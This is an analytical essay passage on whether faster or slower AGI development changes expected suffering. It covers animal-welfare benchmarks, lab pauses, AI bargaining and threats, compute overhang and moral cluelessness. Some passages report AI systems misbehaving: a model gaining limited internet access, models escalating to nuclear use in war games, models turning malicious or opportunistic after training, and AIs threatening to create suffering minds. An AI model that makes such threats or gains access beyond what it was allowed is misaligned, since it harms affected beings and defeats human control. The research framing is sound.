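In this model, having enough time for a different kind of alignment research to succeed raises the chance of a good outcome for animals from 50% to 80%. That research could take much longer than a few months. Dickens describes the post as speculation, so the 30-point gap is only a guess. But Dickens and Eckerström Liedholm, whose headline figures are 70% and 30%, both give reasons to think less time is worse for animals.

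### What people and AI models value now

Eckerström Liedholm cites surveys in which people express some moral concern for farmed and wild animals. They care less about animals they consider pests, such as rats, and about animals that are hard to relate to, such as flies. Most people still buy factory-farmed products, which suggests their concern is weaker than they report. One contributor to the symposium noted that wealthy societies industrialised animal farming while reported concern for animals was growing. An AI that learned its values from what people buy would therefore preserve more suffering than one that learned them from what people tell researchers.

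Published guidelines for AI have mostly ignored animals. According to Eckerström Liedholm, a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents found only two that explicitly mentioned animal welfare, and none of about 70 university courses on AI or computing ethics discussed AI's impact on animals. The European Union's later code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does list risks to non-human welfare among the systemic risks, as *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight* reports.

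Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the values to weigh. This wording would cover digital minds if they are sentient, but it doesn't specify how much weight their welfare should get. Dickens guesses that an AI following the constitution would not ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it served. Dickens also doubts that it should, because an AI that takes drastic action on its own moral views could cause a catastrophe if those views were slightly wrong.

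OpenAI leaves more to the people who instruct its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users. When OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, it made faithfulness to human intent the foundation.

An obedient AI makes lock-in less likely because people can change their minds later, but only if those who control the AI let them. One participant in the symposium preferred obedience because present values are probably wrong and people need time to improve them. Another feared that whoever controlled the AI would never let anyone give it better values.

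#### Tests of what models write

Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* measures how well language models reason about animal welfare. A second model grades each answer on criteria such as whether it considers the animals' interests and suggests less harmful alternatives. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, Grok-4-fast 0.704, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.650 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B 0.555.

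The benchmark has been called ANIMA since May 2026. Inspect Evals' *ANIMA* gives results on each of the 13 criteria for four small or fast models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a version of Grok-4-fast. All four did worst at citing evidence about what animals can feel and at taking precautions with unfamiliar beings that might be sentient. Their scores for taking precautions ranged from 0.25 to 0.48. *MORU*, a companion test about humans, aliens and digital minds, found the same two weaknesses. If digital minds can suffer, a lack of caution about unfamiliar beings could be the most harmful weakness.

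The overall scores are hard to interpret. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* tested one model under several conditions, including instructions to answer as an orthodox follower of Descartes, who thought animals were machines without minds, and as an opponent of discrimination by species. The benchmark ranked the conditions correctly, but all the scores fell between about 0.56 and 0.84. Without special instructions, the model scored 0.79, although it had congratulated a user on a pigskin jacket without mentioning the pig.

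*Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested whether 17 models recognise prejudice against animals and whether they object to it. The models recognised speciesist statements 86% of the time on average, but even the most critical model judged only 53% of the statements morally wrong.

Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* describes a public leaderboard based on ANIMA. Claude Opus 4.5 came last, and the next release, Claude Opus 4.6, came first. The leaderboard's makers credit the line about animals in Claude's constitution, but the two versions may differ in many other ways. Either way, developers can evidently change how a model writes about animals far faster than a society changes its attitudes.

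#### A test of what models do

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by giving them booking tools and 13 travel requests that never mentioned animal welfare. In one request, the user wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The closest match was a bullfight, but the model could also book a flamenco show or a tour of the cathedral roof. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options and recorded 156 results for each model. A model that chose at random would have avoided harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine between 19% and 40%.

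GPT-4.1, the best of the well-known models on AnimalHarmBench 2.0, scored only about 37% on this test. Good answers to questions about animals are therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when it has a different task. But low scores don't prove that the models are indifferent to animals, since the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the best match for the request, and a human travel agent might have booked it too. When the models worked for a fictional company that valued "the people, animals, and places" its trips affected, their scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

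The differences between scenarios are the result most relevant to the timing of AGI. Brazilek and colleagues measured how often searches, news reports and Wikipedia connected each activity with animal welfare. The models tended to avoid an activity more often when its welfare problems had received more publicity, with a rank correlation of 0.58. They avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2% of the time. Thirteen scenarios are too few to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if models absorb objections people have already made publicly. An AGI trained the same way would know far more about the objections to bullfights than about any future objections to the treatment of digital minds.

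### Whether more time would improve values

Recent changes in guidelines suggest that concern can widen within a few years, but a whole population's deeper attitudes may take much longer to change. MacAskill considers whether moral progress comes mainly from new people with fresh views, since older people seldom change theirs. About 0.8% of the population dies each year, so a ten-year delay would replace about 8% of the people now alive. If values improve mainly in this way, a delay of a year or two would do little to improve them.

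Values and institutions can also get worse. MacAskill lists Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus as countries where leaders have recently entrenched and extended their power. If that trend continues, a later AGI might arrive in a world with fewer open societies. MacAskill also thinks that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture enemies for entertainment. The political situation when AGI arrives may therefore matter more for the worst kinds of suffering than the average person's concern for animals does, and nobody can say whether that situation will be better in ten years.

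Barnett, who doubts that human values are better than those AI would develop, objects to treating delay as the safe default. If we have no evidence about what AI will value, we can as easily suppose its values will be better than ours as worse. Delay could then entrench human values that are worse than the AI's. Barnett uses this argument mainly to show that ignorance favours neither side, and prefers to decide by nearer-term effects that people can estimate with some confidence.

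Barnett's reply is a fair one to someone who favours delay merely because the future is uncertain. It is weaker against Eckerström Liedholm, who expects people to use the extra time to improve whatever values AI gets, and whose argument doesn't require AI's own values to be worse than ours. The reply would defeat that argument only if human influence on AI were harmful overall, or if the extra years made no difference to that influence.

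Greater concern for animals might not reduce their suffering. One symposium participant argued that people's intentions have so far been almost unrelated to the total welfare of animals, which has changed mostly because of land use. People who love nature might protect more of it and take it to other planets, while people who dislike wild animals might leave them less room. So r could be negative for wild animals and positive for farmed ones.

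Gaining knowledge is a safer reason to want more time than changing public attitudes, because a discovery about which animals feel pain is less likely to be reversed. AI may speed up that research greatly, but decision-makers would still have to take the results seriously. Wild Animal Initiative thinks whether they do depends partly on whether a respected scientific field already exists when powerful AI arrives. It also suggests that 500 scientists with ten AI assistants each could achieve quite a bit more than 50 scientists with ten each.

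### How much time a slowdown buys

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* the company's delay of at least six weeks, meant to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, published in December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

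In August of that year, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Pauses like these may delay AGI by less than their full length.

With the invented figures for L and r, a delay of two and a half days would reduce the suffering expected from locked-in values by about 1/700,000 of S. That is still more than 10,000 times the effect of starting expansion a year later. However, the formula assumes that values improve a little every day, and two and a half days is probably too short to find out something like whether insects feel pain.

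Extra time reduces suffering only if people do something useful with it. Suppose ten researchers are working on how AI should treat beings that might be sentient, and AGI is two years away. A one-year delay would add ten person-years of work, while hiring ten more researchers now would add twenty. A pause that developers spend entirely on security might still prevent people from losing control of AI, but it would do little to change which values a controlled AI served.

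Small amounts of well-aimed work may have large effects. In *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) gave one copy of Llama 3.1 8B extra training on artificial documents that showed concern for animals, and gave another copy similar training on documents about urban density. The copy trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on the Animal Harm Benchmark, and the other scored 44.8%. In the earlier tests by Sentient Futures, about 3,000 artificial training examples raised Llama 3.1 8B from last place to first.

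Brazilek and Tidmarsh also helped to create the benchmark, and a higher score might only mean that the model had learned to write what the grader rewarded. They would need a test like the travel bookings to show that the model's behaviour had changed. If it had, a few people at each AI company could do more for animals in a month than a year's delay would if nobody used the extra time.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Researchers could spend those days studying their strongest system before using it to help build the next one, and they would have enough time to run every test described here.

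## Rivalry between developers and conflict between AI systems

A developer that waits 14 days gives its competitors that much time to catch up. Powerful AI systems with different aims may threaten one another, so the number of groups that reach AGI, and the gaps between them, could affect suffering whatever values each group has.

### Why threats could cause so much suffering

Most of the suffering described so far would be a by-product. An AI that runs painful experiments does so for the results, and would switch to a painless method that worked as well and used fewer resources. But an AI that makes a threat has a reason to threaten whatever its opponent most wants to prevent. If the opponent cares about sentient beings, that may be their suffering, and worse suffering makes a stronger threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that AIs could make such threats even if none of them valued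 suffering for its own sake.

Two AIs that cared only about paperclips would threaten each other's paperclips, and any suffering would be incidental. An AI that served compassionate people would be easier to blackmail with threats to cause suffering. A mixture of humane and ruthless AIs could therefore be worse than a world in which every AI was indifferent to suffering.

Carrying out a threat after the opponent has refused uses up resources and gains nothing, so both sides would normally prefer to settle. That is a good reason to expect most disputes to end without catastrophe. But people still fight wars that usually leave both sides worse off, and the Center expects the known causes of war between rational opponents to apply to AIs too.

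### How a threat comes to be carried out

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing the energy of 100 stars. They could take 50 each. B could instead demand 80 and threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds if A refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost B the energy of 10 stars it already owns, and neither side would get any of the 100. If B thinks A will give in with probability q, the threat is worth

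80q − 10(1 − q)

which is more than 50 when q is above two thirds.

A can protect itself by making itself unable to give in and proving this to B. B would then see that q is zero and accept half. But suppose B has estimated q at 90%, which makes the threat worth 71 stars, and has already built a successor that will carry out the threat automatically. A has bound itself to refuse, expecting B to notice in time. B's successor then creates the suffering, even though both choices were reasonable given what each side believed about the other.

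DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a similar failure without a threat. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something before either can check what the other has done. Each could have promised to lower its demand if the two clashed, but an opponent that knew about the promise could exploit it by demanding more, so both have a reason to make their demands unconditional.

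*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* illustrates this kind of commitment with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In its example, one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel. The other driver then has to swerve, unless they have already thrown out their own.

More intelligence may not prevent conflict between AI systems. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, even extremely capable agents might start from different assumptions and so make incompatible demands. Being able to read each other's code might help them find a safe agreement, but it would also make aggressive commitments more believable and so more tempting.

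DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* adds a period before the bargaining starts, when each AI decides what to commit to and what to find out about its rival. An AI that isn't ready to commit might deliberately avoid learning what its rival has committed to, so that the rival gains nothing by committing first. If both AIs do this, they may lock in incompatible demands before either finds out.

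### Making threats less harmful

The Center works on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. These changes reduce the harm from failed negotiations without requiring anyone to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a joint successor. One demands half the say no matter what, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but add a clause saying that if the talks fail, they will compete for control without the device. The clause would apply only if both AIs had it, and it would make failure much less damaging.

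AIs might also agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This would reduce suffering only if the simulation contained no sentient soldiers.

A third design is a surrogate goal, an extra aim that draws threats away from what matters. Suppose someone threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business. If the AI representing the business cares as much about preventing that person from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements, they can threaten to burn the money instead. The AI is equally likely to give in, but if it refuses, the business suffers no harm.

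Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario. A model passed if it gave in to both threats equally often. Telling a model to adopt the goal worked badly. Further training worked best, closely followed by a procedure in which the model spots a money-burning threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and answers the rewritten version in a separate conversation that never mentions surrogate goals.

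The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The experiment used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse, and it tested only the target of the threat. A threatener would still have to believe that the AI cared about the burning money.

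DiGiovanni thinks a surrogate goal may work only if an AI adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. Otherwise the AI could make high demands knowing that its successor will face only harmless threats, and its opponents would have little reason to cooperate. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, if they barred an AI from changing its values without human approval as a precaution, and a war between AIs then killed everyone, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal.

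### How today's models bargain

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time, announcing an intention and then taking an action that could differ from it. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the violence. Conflict sped up when both sides' threats were highly believable, so better ways to prove commitments may not keep the peace.

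Deadlines changed how the models played. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne reports that one model seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A race to build AGI could create similar deadlines. However, every game had a winner, so the models may have played to win a contest rather than to survive a crisis.

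Bargaining with lower stakes often succeeds. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), AI driving agents reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials. Conflict escalated in all 330 failures but in only 2.7% of the agreements (about 20 trials), so talks with escalating conflict failed about 94% of the time. Escalation may have been a symptom of incompatible demands rather than the cause of failure. In the successful talks, agents under pressure more often lowered their demands, even if the argument continued.

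Language models can also do well when they meet the same opponent repeatedly. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered them in a tournament against 240 standard strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The models matched or beat the best of these strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They also detected changes in an opponent's approach within a few rounds. However, an AI that has made an irreversible threat cannot adjust in a later round.

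Competition may make models less cooperative. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that models almost always chose well in games where the players' interests agreed. But when different models played each other, those that did best against copies of themselves lost the most. A developer whose AI keeps losing this way has a reason to make it less cooperative. Training can also do this unintentionally. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models that began with cooperative tendencies became opportunistic after ordinary reinforcement learning with other agents. The researchers adapted a training method that accounts for how opponents learn to make models cooperative but hard to exploit, though developers in a hurry might not use it.

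#### Spite

An AI might also come to want others to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a study, then unpublished, of whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. There is already evidence that narrow training can affect a model's behavior more broadly. The Center's *Research overview* reports that models trained only to write insecure computer code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, with misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

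A spiteful AI would be dangerous in a dispute because it would gain rather than lose by carrying out a threat. In the 100-star example, if B valued A's loss as much as 20 stars, the threat would be worth making whenever q was above about 57%, instead of 67%. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* warns that removing spite could also do harm, because rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they thought would not retaliate. It still considers reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm.

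### How speed changes the risk

The expected suffering from conflict is roughly

m × f × C

where m is the chance that two or more AI powers are strong enough to threaten each other seriously, f is the chance that such a conflict ends in disaster, and C is the suffering that follows. Acceleration could reduce m while increasing f. If it lowered m from 60% to 50% but raised f from 1% to 1.3%, expected suffering would rise by about 8%. The two effects would cancel if f rose only to 1.2%.

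Racing may raise f because precautions against rare disasters do little for an AI's average performance, and a developer who spends time on them may fall behind. The Center also worries that companies training their AIs separately may give them incompatible ideas of fairness. One AI might consider equal shares fair, while another might want shares proportional to computing power. Each could then refuse the other's offer as unfair. With more time, developers could compare these standards and build tools for checking commitments.

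Few people would use that time for this purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports early tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but says very limited capacity is holding the programme back. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to adopt these improvements by default, though not with overwhelming confidence. If that is right, delay would help mainly by preventing people or early AIs from making careless commitments first.

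Faster development could reduce m by leaving one developer far ahead. If the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival and AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every three months, they are four times as capable. At that faster pace, the same six-month lead could be enough to prevent a contest between equals.

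Such a lead could also start a conflict. A rival that expects to be helpless in six months has a reason to threaten or attack now. The leader could promise restraint, but everyone would know that it would soon be strong enough to break the promise. Not every kind of acceleration widens the lead, however. Extra money for the front-runner probably would, but published methods and stolen models would help everyone else catch up.

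A pause in AI development could help prevent conflict between AI systems, but it could also lead more groups to reach AGI at about the same time. Governments could use the pause to negotiate, inspect data centres and agree on how AIs may make commitments. But if it bound only the leading companies, others could close the gap. Even a pause that applied to every developer would let latecomers build power stations and data centres unless it also covered that construction.

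### The jump when a pause ends

A common objection to pausing AI development is often called the "compute overhang" argument. If developers stop training larger models while data centres keep adding chips and algorithms keep improving, the first models after the pause could be far more powerful than the last ones before it.

Suppose the stock of suitable chips doubles each year, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result each year. After a three-year pause, developers would have eight times as many chips and could get eight times as much out of each one, so they could train a model with 64 times the effective computing power. If the pause also froze the number of chips, the increase would be eightfold. If it also slowed research, so that algorithms improved only as much as they normally do in one year, the increase would be twofold.

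The argument holds only if manufacturers keep making chips when nobody is buying them for the largest training runs, and developers can quickly switch those chips to training. Researchers must also find better algorithms without testing them on large models, and the limit must end suddenly. Governments could instead double the limit every few months and stop if something went wrong.

In the example, the jump would bring developers roughly to where they would have been without a pause, delayed only by the time needed to train the new model, so most of the delay to AGI could disappear. People would keep whatever preparation they had done, but would not have been able to study the models in between. The danger of conflict would be greatest if several groups made the jump at once, because each would know little about its own system and even less about the others.

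Supporters of a pause reply that a well-enforced one would also limit hardware. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe applications. Such an agreement could prevent most of the jump if it controlled chips and restricted research. Chips are easier to control than ideas because inspectors can count them. As ideas accumulate, smaller and more easily hidden collections of chips become dangerous. A long halt might therefore need surveillance so extensive that whoever ran it would hold enormous power.

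### One dominant power or many

If one power controls everything, it has nobody to fight, but nobody can stop it if it is cruel or mistaken. But concentration alone affects expected suffering less than it seems to. Suppose each power has a 5% chance of being cruel. With one power, there is a 5% chance that a cruel power controls all resources. With ten equal powers, cruel ones control 5% of the resources on average. Having a single power makes the worst case far more likely, but the expected amount of cruelty is the same, as is the expected amount of moral error.

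Concentration of power increases expected suffering if cruel people are better than others at winning total power, as MacAskill suspects and research cited by the Center suggests. It also does so if rival powers would have restrained the cruel ones, or if one power's better example would have led others to correct their mistakes.

Having many powers adds the risk of conflict. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of a war or a failed threat that fills both their territories with suffering. The expected share of resources affected is about 1% with two powers, 4% with five and 9% with ten. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but alliances might prevent some conflicts and enlarge others. Great distances would make conquest harder but protect less against threats, because a power can create the threatened suffering on its own territory.

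Competition could also select for indifference. If humane treatment of digital workers cut a civilisation's growth from 5% to 4% a year, a ruthless rival that started at the same size would be about 120 times as large after 500 years. Shulman's point that an expanding civilisation loses almost nothing by postponing its kindness doesn't apply here, since these workers would be doing the expanding. The selection would be weak if painless workers were just as productive, or if the powers could enforce a common standard.

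Several powers can also trade with each other. A power that cares strongly about suffering might give up some territory in return for a ban on cruel simulations everywhere. A single indifferent ruler would have no reason to grant such a ban. Whether many powers are better than one thus depends largely on whether they can make and keep agreements.

Acceleration seems more likely to increase suffering from conflict if it comes from a close race, because there are then still many rivals and they have less time to reach agreements. It could reduce that suffering if it gave a humane and careful developer a secure lead. DiGiovanni lists the instructions for a jointly trained successor among the things AIs might bargain over. Such a successor would have no rival of similar strength and would serve more than one party's values, but the parties would have to agree on its instructions before any of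 them had locked in a demand the others couldn't accept.

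## How confident anyone can be about the answer

Rivalry could make faster development better or worse, depending on who gets ahead, and the effects on control and values could also be good or bad. A few people have still published overall probabilities that combine all these effects.

### The published probabilities

Tomasik keeps a table of his beliefs on the website Reducing Suffering. In it, he gives a 50% chance that faster technological innovation in general increases net suffering in the far future. This is the closest entry to the question of AI speed, as the table has no entry on when AGI arrives. Tomasik's friend Pablo Stafforini answered an earlier version of the table in *My beliefs* (2015) and revised his answers five years later in *My beliefs, updated*.

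| Statement | Tomasik, 2015 | Tomasik, latest | Stafforini, 2015 | Stafforini, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster technological innovation increases net suffering in the far future | 55% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Faster economic growth causes net suffering in the far future | 43% | 47% | 55% | 50% |
| Human-controlled AGI would mean less suffering than uncontrolled AGI | 65% | 52% | 5% | 5% |
| Human-inspired colonisation of space causes net suffering, if it happens | 71% | 72% | 1% | 10% |

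These answers are two friends' individual judgements. Stafforini hid Tomasik's answers and reordered the questions before starting, so he at least didn't copy them. Tomasik calls most of his numbers quick intuitive guesses, so the gap between 50% for technology and 47% for growth is too small to matter.

The largest gap, on colonisation, comes partly from different definitions of "net suffering". Tomasik leaves happiness out of it, but Stafforini took it to mean more suffering than happiness, which he thought very unlikely in a future run by people who strongly prefer happiness. Stafforini added that he would put the chance at 99% if Tomasik meant more suffering than before colonisation. That reading is much closer to Tomasik's, and on it Stafforini was more confident than Tomasik that colonisation adds suffering. The two readings still differ somewhat, because Tomasik compares colonisation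 with what would happen without it, which might include colonisation by aliens.

The same confusion may affect the entry on technology. If Stafforini was thinking of the balance between suffering and happiness there too, the matching 55% figures were answers to different questions.

Stafforini and Tomasik do disagree about what would happen if people lost control of AGI. Stafforini thinks an uncontrolled AGI would probably cause no suffering, while people in control of AGI would create some suffering and much more happiness. Tomasik thinks that what an uncontrolled AGI built might be similar enough to animals to count as sentient. Someone who agrees with Stafforini should expect acceleration to reduce suffering to the extent that it makes losing control more likely, but could still oppose it because of the lost happiness.

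Tomasik's figure on control fell from 65% to 52%, but the question also changed. The earlier version was about what he would believe after another ten years of thinking about the problem, so the 65% was partly a forecast of his own opinion.

The researcher Jacy Anthis (2021) keeps a similar list in *My Answers to the Big Questions*, last updated in March 2026. It covers some of what the answer depends on, but has no entry on speed or total suffering. Anthis gives a 67% chance that artificial consciousness will emerge as AI becomes more capable, and a 75% chance that a single superintelligence will become more powerful than any government before it has a rival. Someone who shared these views would give a lot of weight to digital minds and less to conflict between equally powerful rivals. But Anthis doesn't think there is a fact of the matter about what is conscious, so the 67% is partly a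 forecast of how people will come to use the word.

Anthis also records every change to the list. In early 2022, it showed a 50% chance of AGI by 2062; by March 2026, that date had moved to 2032. Events forced that revision, but nobody will get similar feedback on an estimate of suffering in the far future.

A 50% probability that acceleration increases suffering doesn't make its expected effect zero. If acceleration had a 50% chance of adding 1,000 units of suffering and a 50% chance of preventing 10, it would add 495 units in expectation.

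### Why expansion is easier to judge than speed

Tomasik's 72% estimate applies only if colonisation happens. The date of AGI also affects whether colonisation happens, who is in charge and how they behave, and these effects can outweigh a fairly confident view about expansion.

McAleese's guesses imply that accelerating AI by a year makes expansion about 0.06 percentage points more likely, by sparing civilisation a year of other dangers, and makes losing control of AI one percentage point more likely. Let S be the average suffering in an expanding future. The extra chance of expansion then adds 0.06% of S to expected suffering. The extra chance of losing control changes expected suffering by 1% of the difference in suffering between uncontrolled and human-controlled AI. If this difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of half of S, the effect through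 control is typically around 0.5% of S in either direction, about eight times the effect through expansion.

On these assumptions, someone certain that expansion adds suffering would put the chance that acceleration does too at only about 55%. Someone 72% sure, who thought expansion would otherwise reduce suffering by the same amount, would put it at about 52%. Doubts about how speed affects values and conflict would bring the figure even closer to 50%.

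Tomasik makes a similar judgement, without this kind of calculation, about the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. Even if the whole movement worked on reducing suffering, he might put its chance of reducing suffering in the far future at no more than 60% to 65%, because long-run effects are so hard to predict.

### Two kinds of ignorance

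Someone who knows nothing about a coin can reasonably give heads a 50% chance. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why a 50% guess about the distant future may be less justified.

Greaves begins with an easy case. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. A murderous dictator might be born in the next century as a result. But not helping her is just as likely to have that result, because any such story about one choice is equally plausible about the other. The actual effects could be enormous, but they cancel out when we compare the expected value of the two choices.

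In the harder case, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think one option's distant effects would be better, reasons to think they would be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that hands out malaria nets. Saving children's lives also changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are about different things, so there is no reason to expect them to balance exactly. Greaves concludes that no plausible principle requires people to settle on a probability of 50% whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

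Faster AI development might bring cures sooner or give a humane developer a secure lead, but it might also make expansion more likely and leave less time to learn which beings can suffer. Earlier cures and worse knowledge about sentience are not equal and opposite effects.

Some philosophers represent this state of mind with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it has higher expected value under every probability in the range. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argued that this rule is plausible and conflicts with many priorities effective altruists have proposed.

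A range of estimates responds differently to a small extra benefit than a 50% guess does. Suppose someone's best estimate is that acceleration would leave total suffering exactly unchanged, and they then learn that it would also spare hospital patients 1 unit of suffering. Their estimate now favours acceleration. If their estimates instead ran from 1,000 units prevented to 1,000 units added, the same news would shift the range to between 1,001 prevented and 999 added, which still favours neither side.

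### Futures that nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni, who also works on bargaining between AIs, has taken this problem further. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary written for the EA Forum, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. To prefer one action to another because of all its consequences, people need some reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, who could add up those consequences, would rate it higher.
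2. If their picture of the consequences is too coarse, they have no reason to expect a higher rating, a lower one or an equal one.
3. Everyone's picture of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse. It lumps very different futures together and leaves others out altogether.

It follows that concern for all beings, everywhere and for all time, gives nobody a justified preference for any action over any other. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

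The third step is the easiest to dispute. DiGiovanni gives an example in an earlier essay, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), which considers research meant to stop AI from taking power from people. The effect of this research on the chance of a takeover might be anywhere from a 2 percentage point decrease to a 1 point increase, since it could also speed up AI or make companies complacent. Its effect on the chance that benevolent people end up in charge might be anywhere from a half-point decrease to a 1 point increase. Whether the research does good overall depends on which values within these ranges are right. DiGiovanni made up the ranges, and he argues that nothing justifies narrower ones.

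A campaign to delay AI faces similar doubts. Its supporters would have to know both that a later AGI would mean less suffering and that their campaign would delay it. Anthropic's six-week delay may postpone AGI by only two or three days, and a partial pause could make the race to AGI closer.

DiGiovanni thinks the considerations nobody has thought of don't cancel out as they do in the example of the old lady, because people discover considerations in a biased way. They notice ideas that interest them or that justify doing something. Each discovery is therefore also some evidence about what remains undiscovered, and it's unclear how much anyone should change their mind in response.

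DiGiovanni also points to past discoveries that reversed people's views. Persuading people to eat less beef seemed clearly good for animals until advocates noticed that many would eat chicken instead, and it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. In his question-and-answer session, *AMA* (2026), a questioner replied that people had known about most of his examples for years but had misjudged them. In the questioner's experience, recent work had mostly made old ideas more precise. DiGiovanni answered that people had given those risks too little weight because they had known about them only vaguely.

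The questioner has a point about acceleration, since Tomasik was already writing about expansion and uncontrolled AI by 2014. But more precise work can also reverse an answer. For example, replacing farm animals with cultivated meat stops looking like a large reduction in suffering once someone estimates how many insects would live on the land farmers no longer needed.

### Acting on a best guess

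One reply is that people have to choose something, so they might as well use their best estimate. Greaves allows that this reply may be correct. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) defends a version of it, in which people do have estimates of very uncertain things, but the estimates are fragile. Lewis's example is whether economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future. Lewis would expect to have a different central estimate after an hour, a week or a decade of thought, but to be only slightly less uncertain. Lewis takes this as a reason to spend more effort on such questions and less on easier questions that matter less.

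Lewis also argues that people make better decisions when they commit to precise numbers, and that forecasters do better than chance even on hard questions about world politics. DiGiovanni doubts that this skill carries over to the long-run future. Political forecasters deal with familiar forces over a few years and find out whether they were right, while nobody can check a forecast about civilisations around other stars.

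The best-guess approach has a more practical weakness when applied to acceleration. The published guesses lie between 50% and 55%, and they concern technology in general. A week's reading could reverse a view held that weakly, so such a view is a poor basis for trying to change the speed of a whole industry, though a better one for doing more reading, as Lewis suggests.

#### Preferences that come in degrees

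Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, accepts ranges of estimates but rejects the maximality rule. Suppose an action would add a nanosecond of torture on the most pessimistic estimate and prevent an enormous amount on the most optimistic one. Under the rule, the action is no better than doing nothing. Vinding finds this implausible and proposes that one action can be better than another to some degree.

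One simple measure, which he offers only as an illustration, compares an action with doing nothing. If the estimated benefit runs from a low value a, below zero, to a high value b, above zero, the degree is

(a + b) ÷ (b − a)

A range from −1 to 100 gives a degree of 0.98, which is almost full support. But if estimates for delaying AGI run from 1,000 units of suffering added to 1,200 prevented, the degree is 200 ÷ 2,200, or about 0.09. Vinding concedes that when the result is near zero, the comparison may be too vague to favour either option. So his proposal resolves cluelessness about some actions, but probably not about the speed of AI unless someone can narrow the range considerably.

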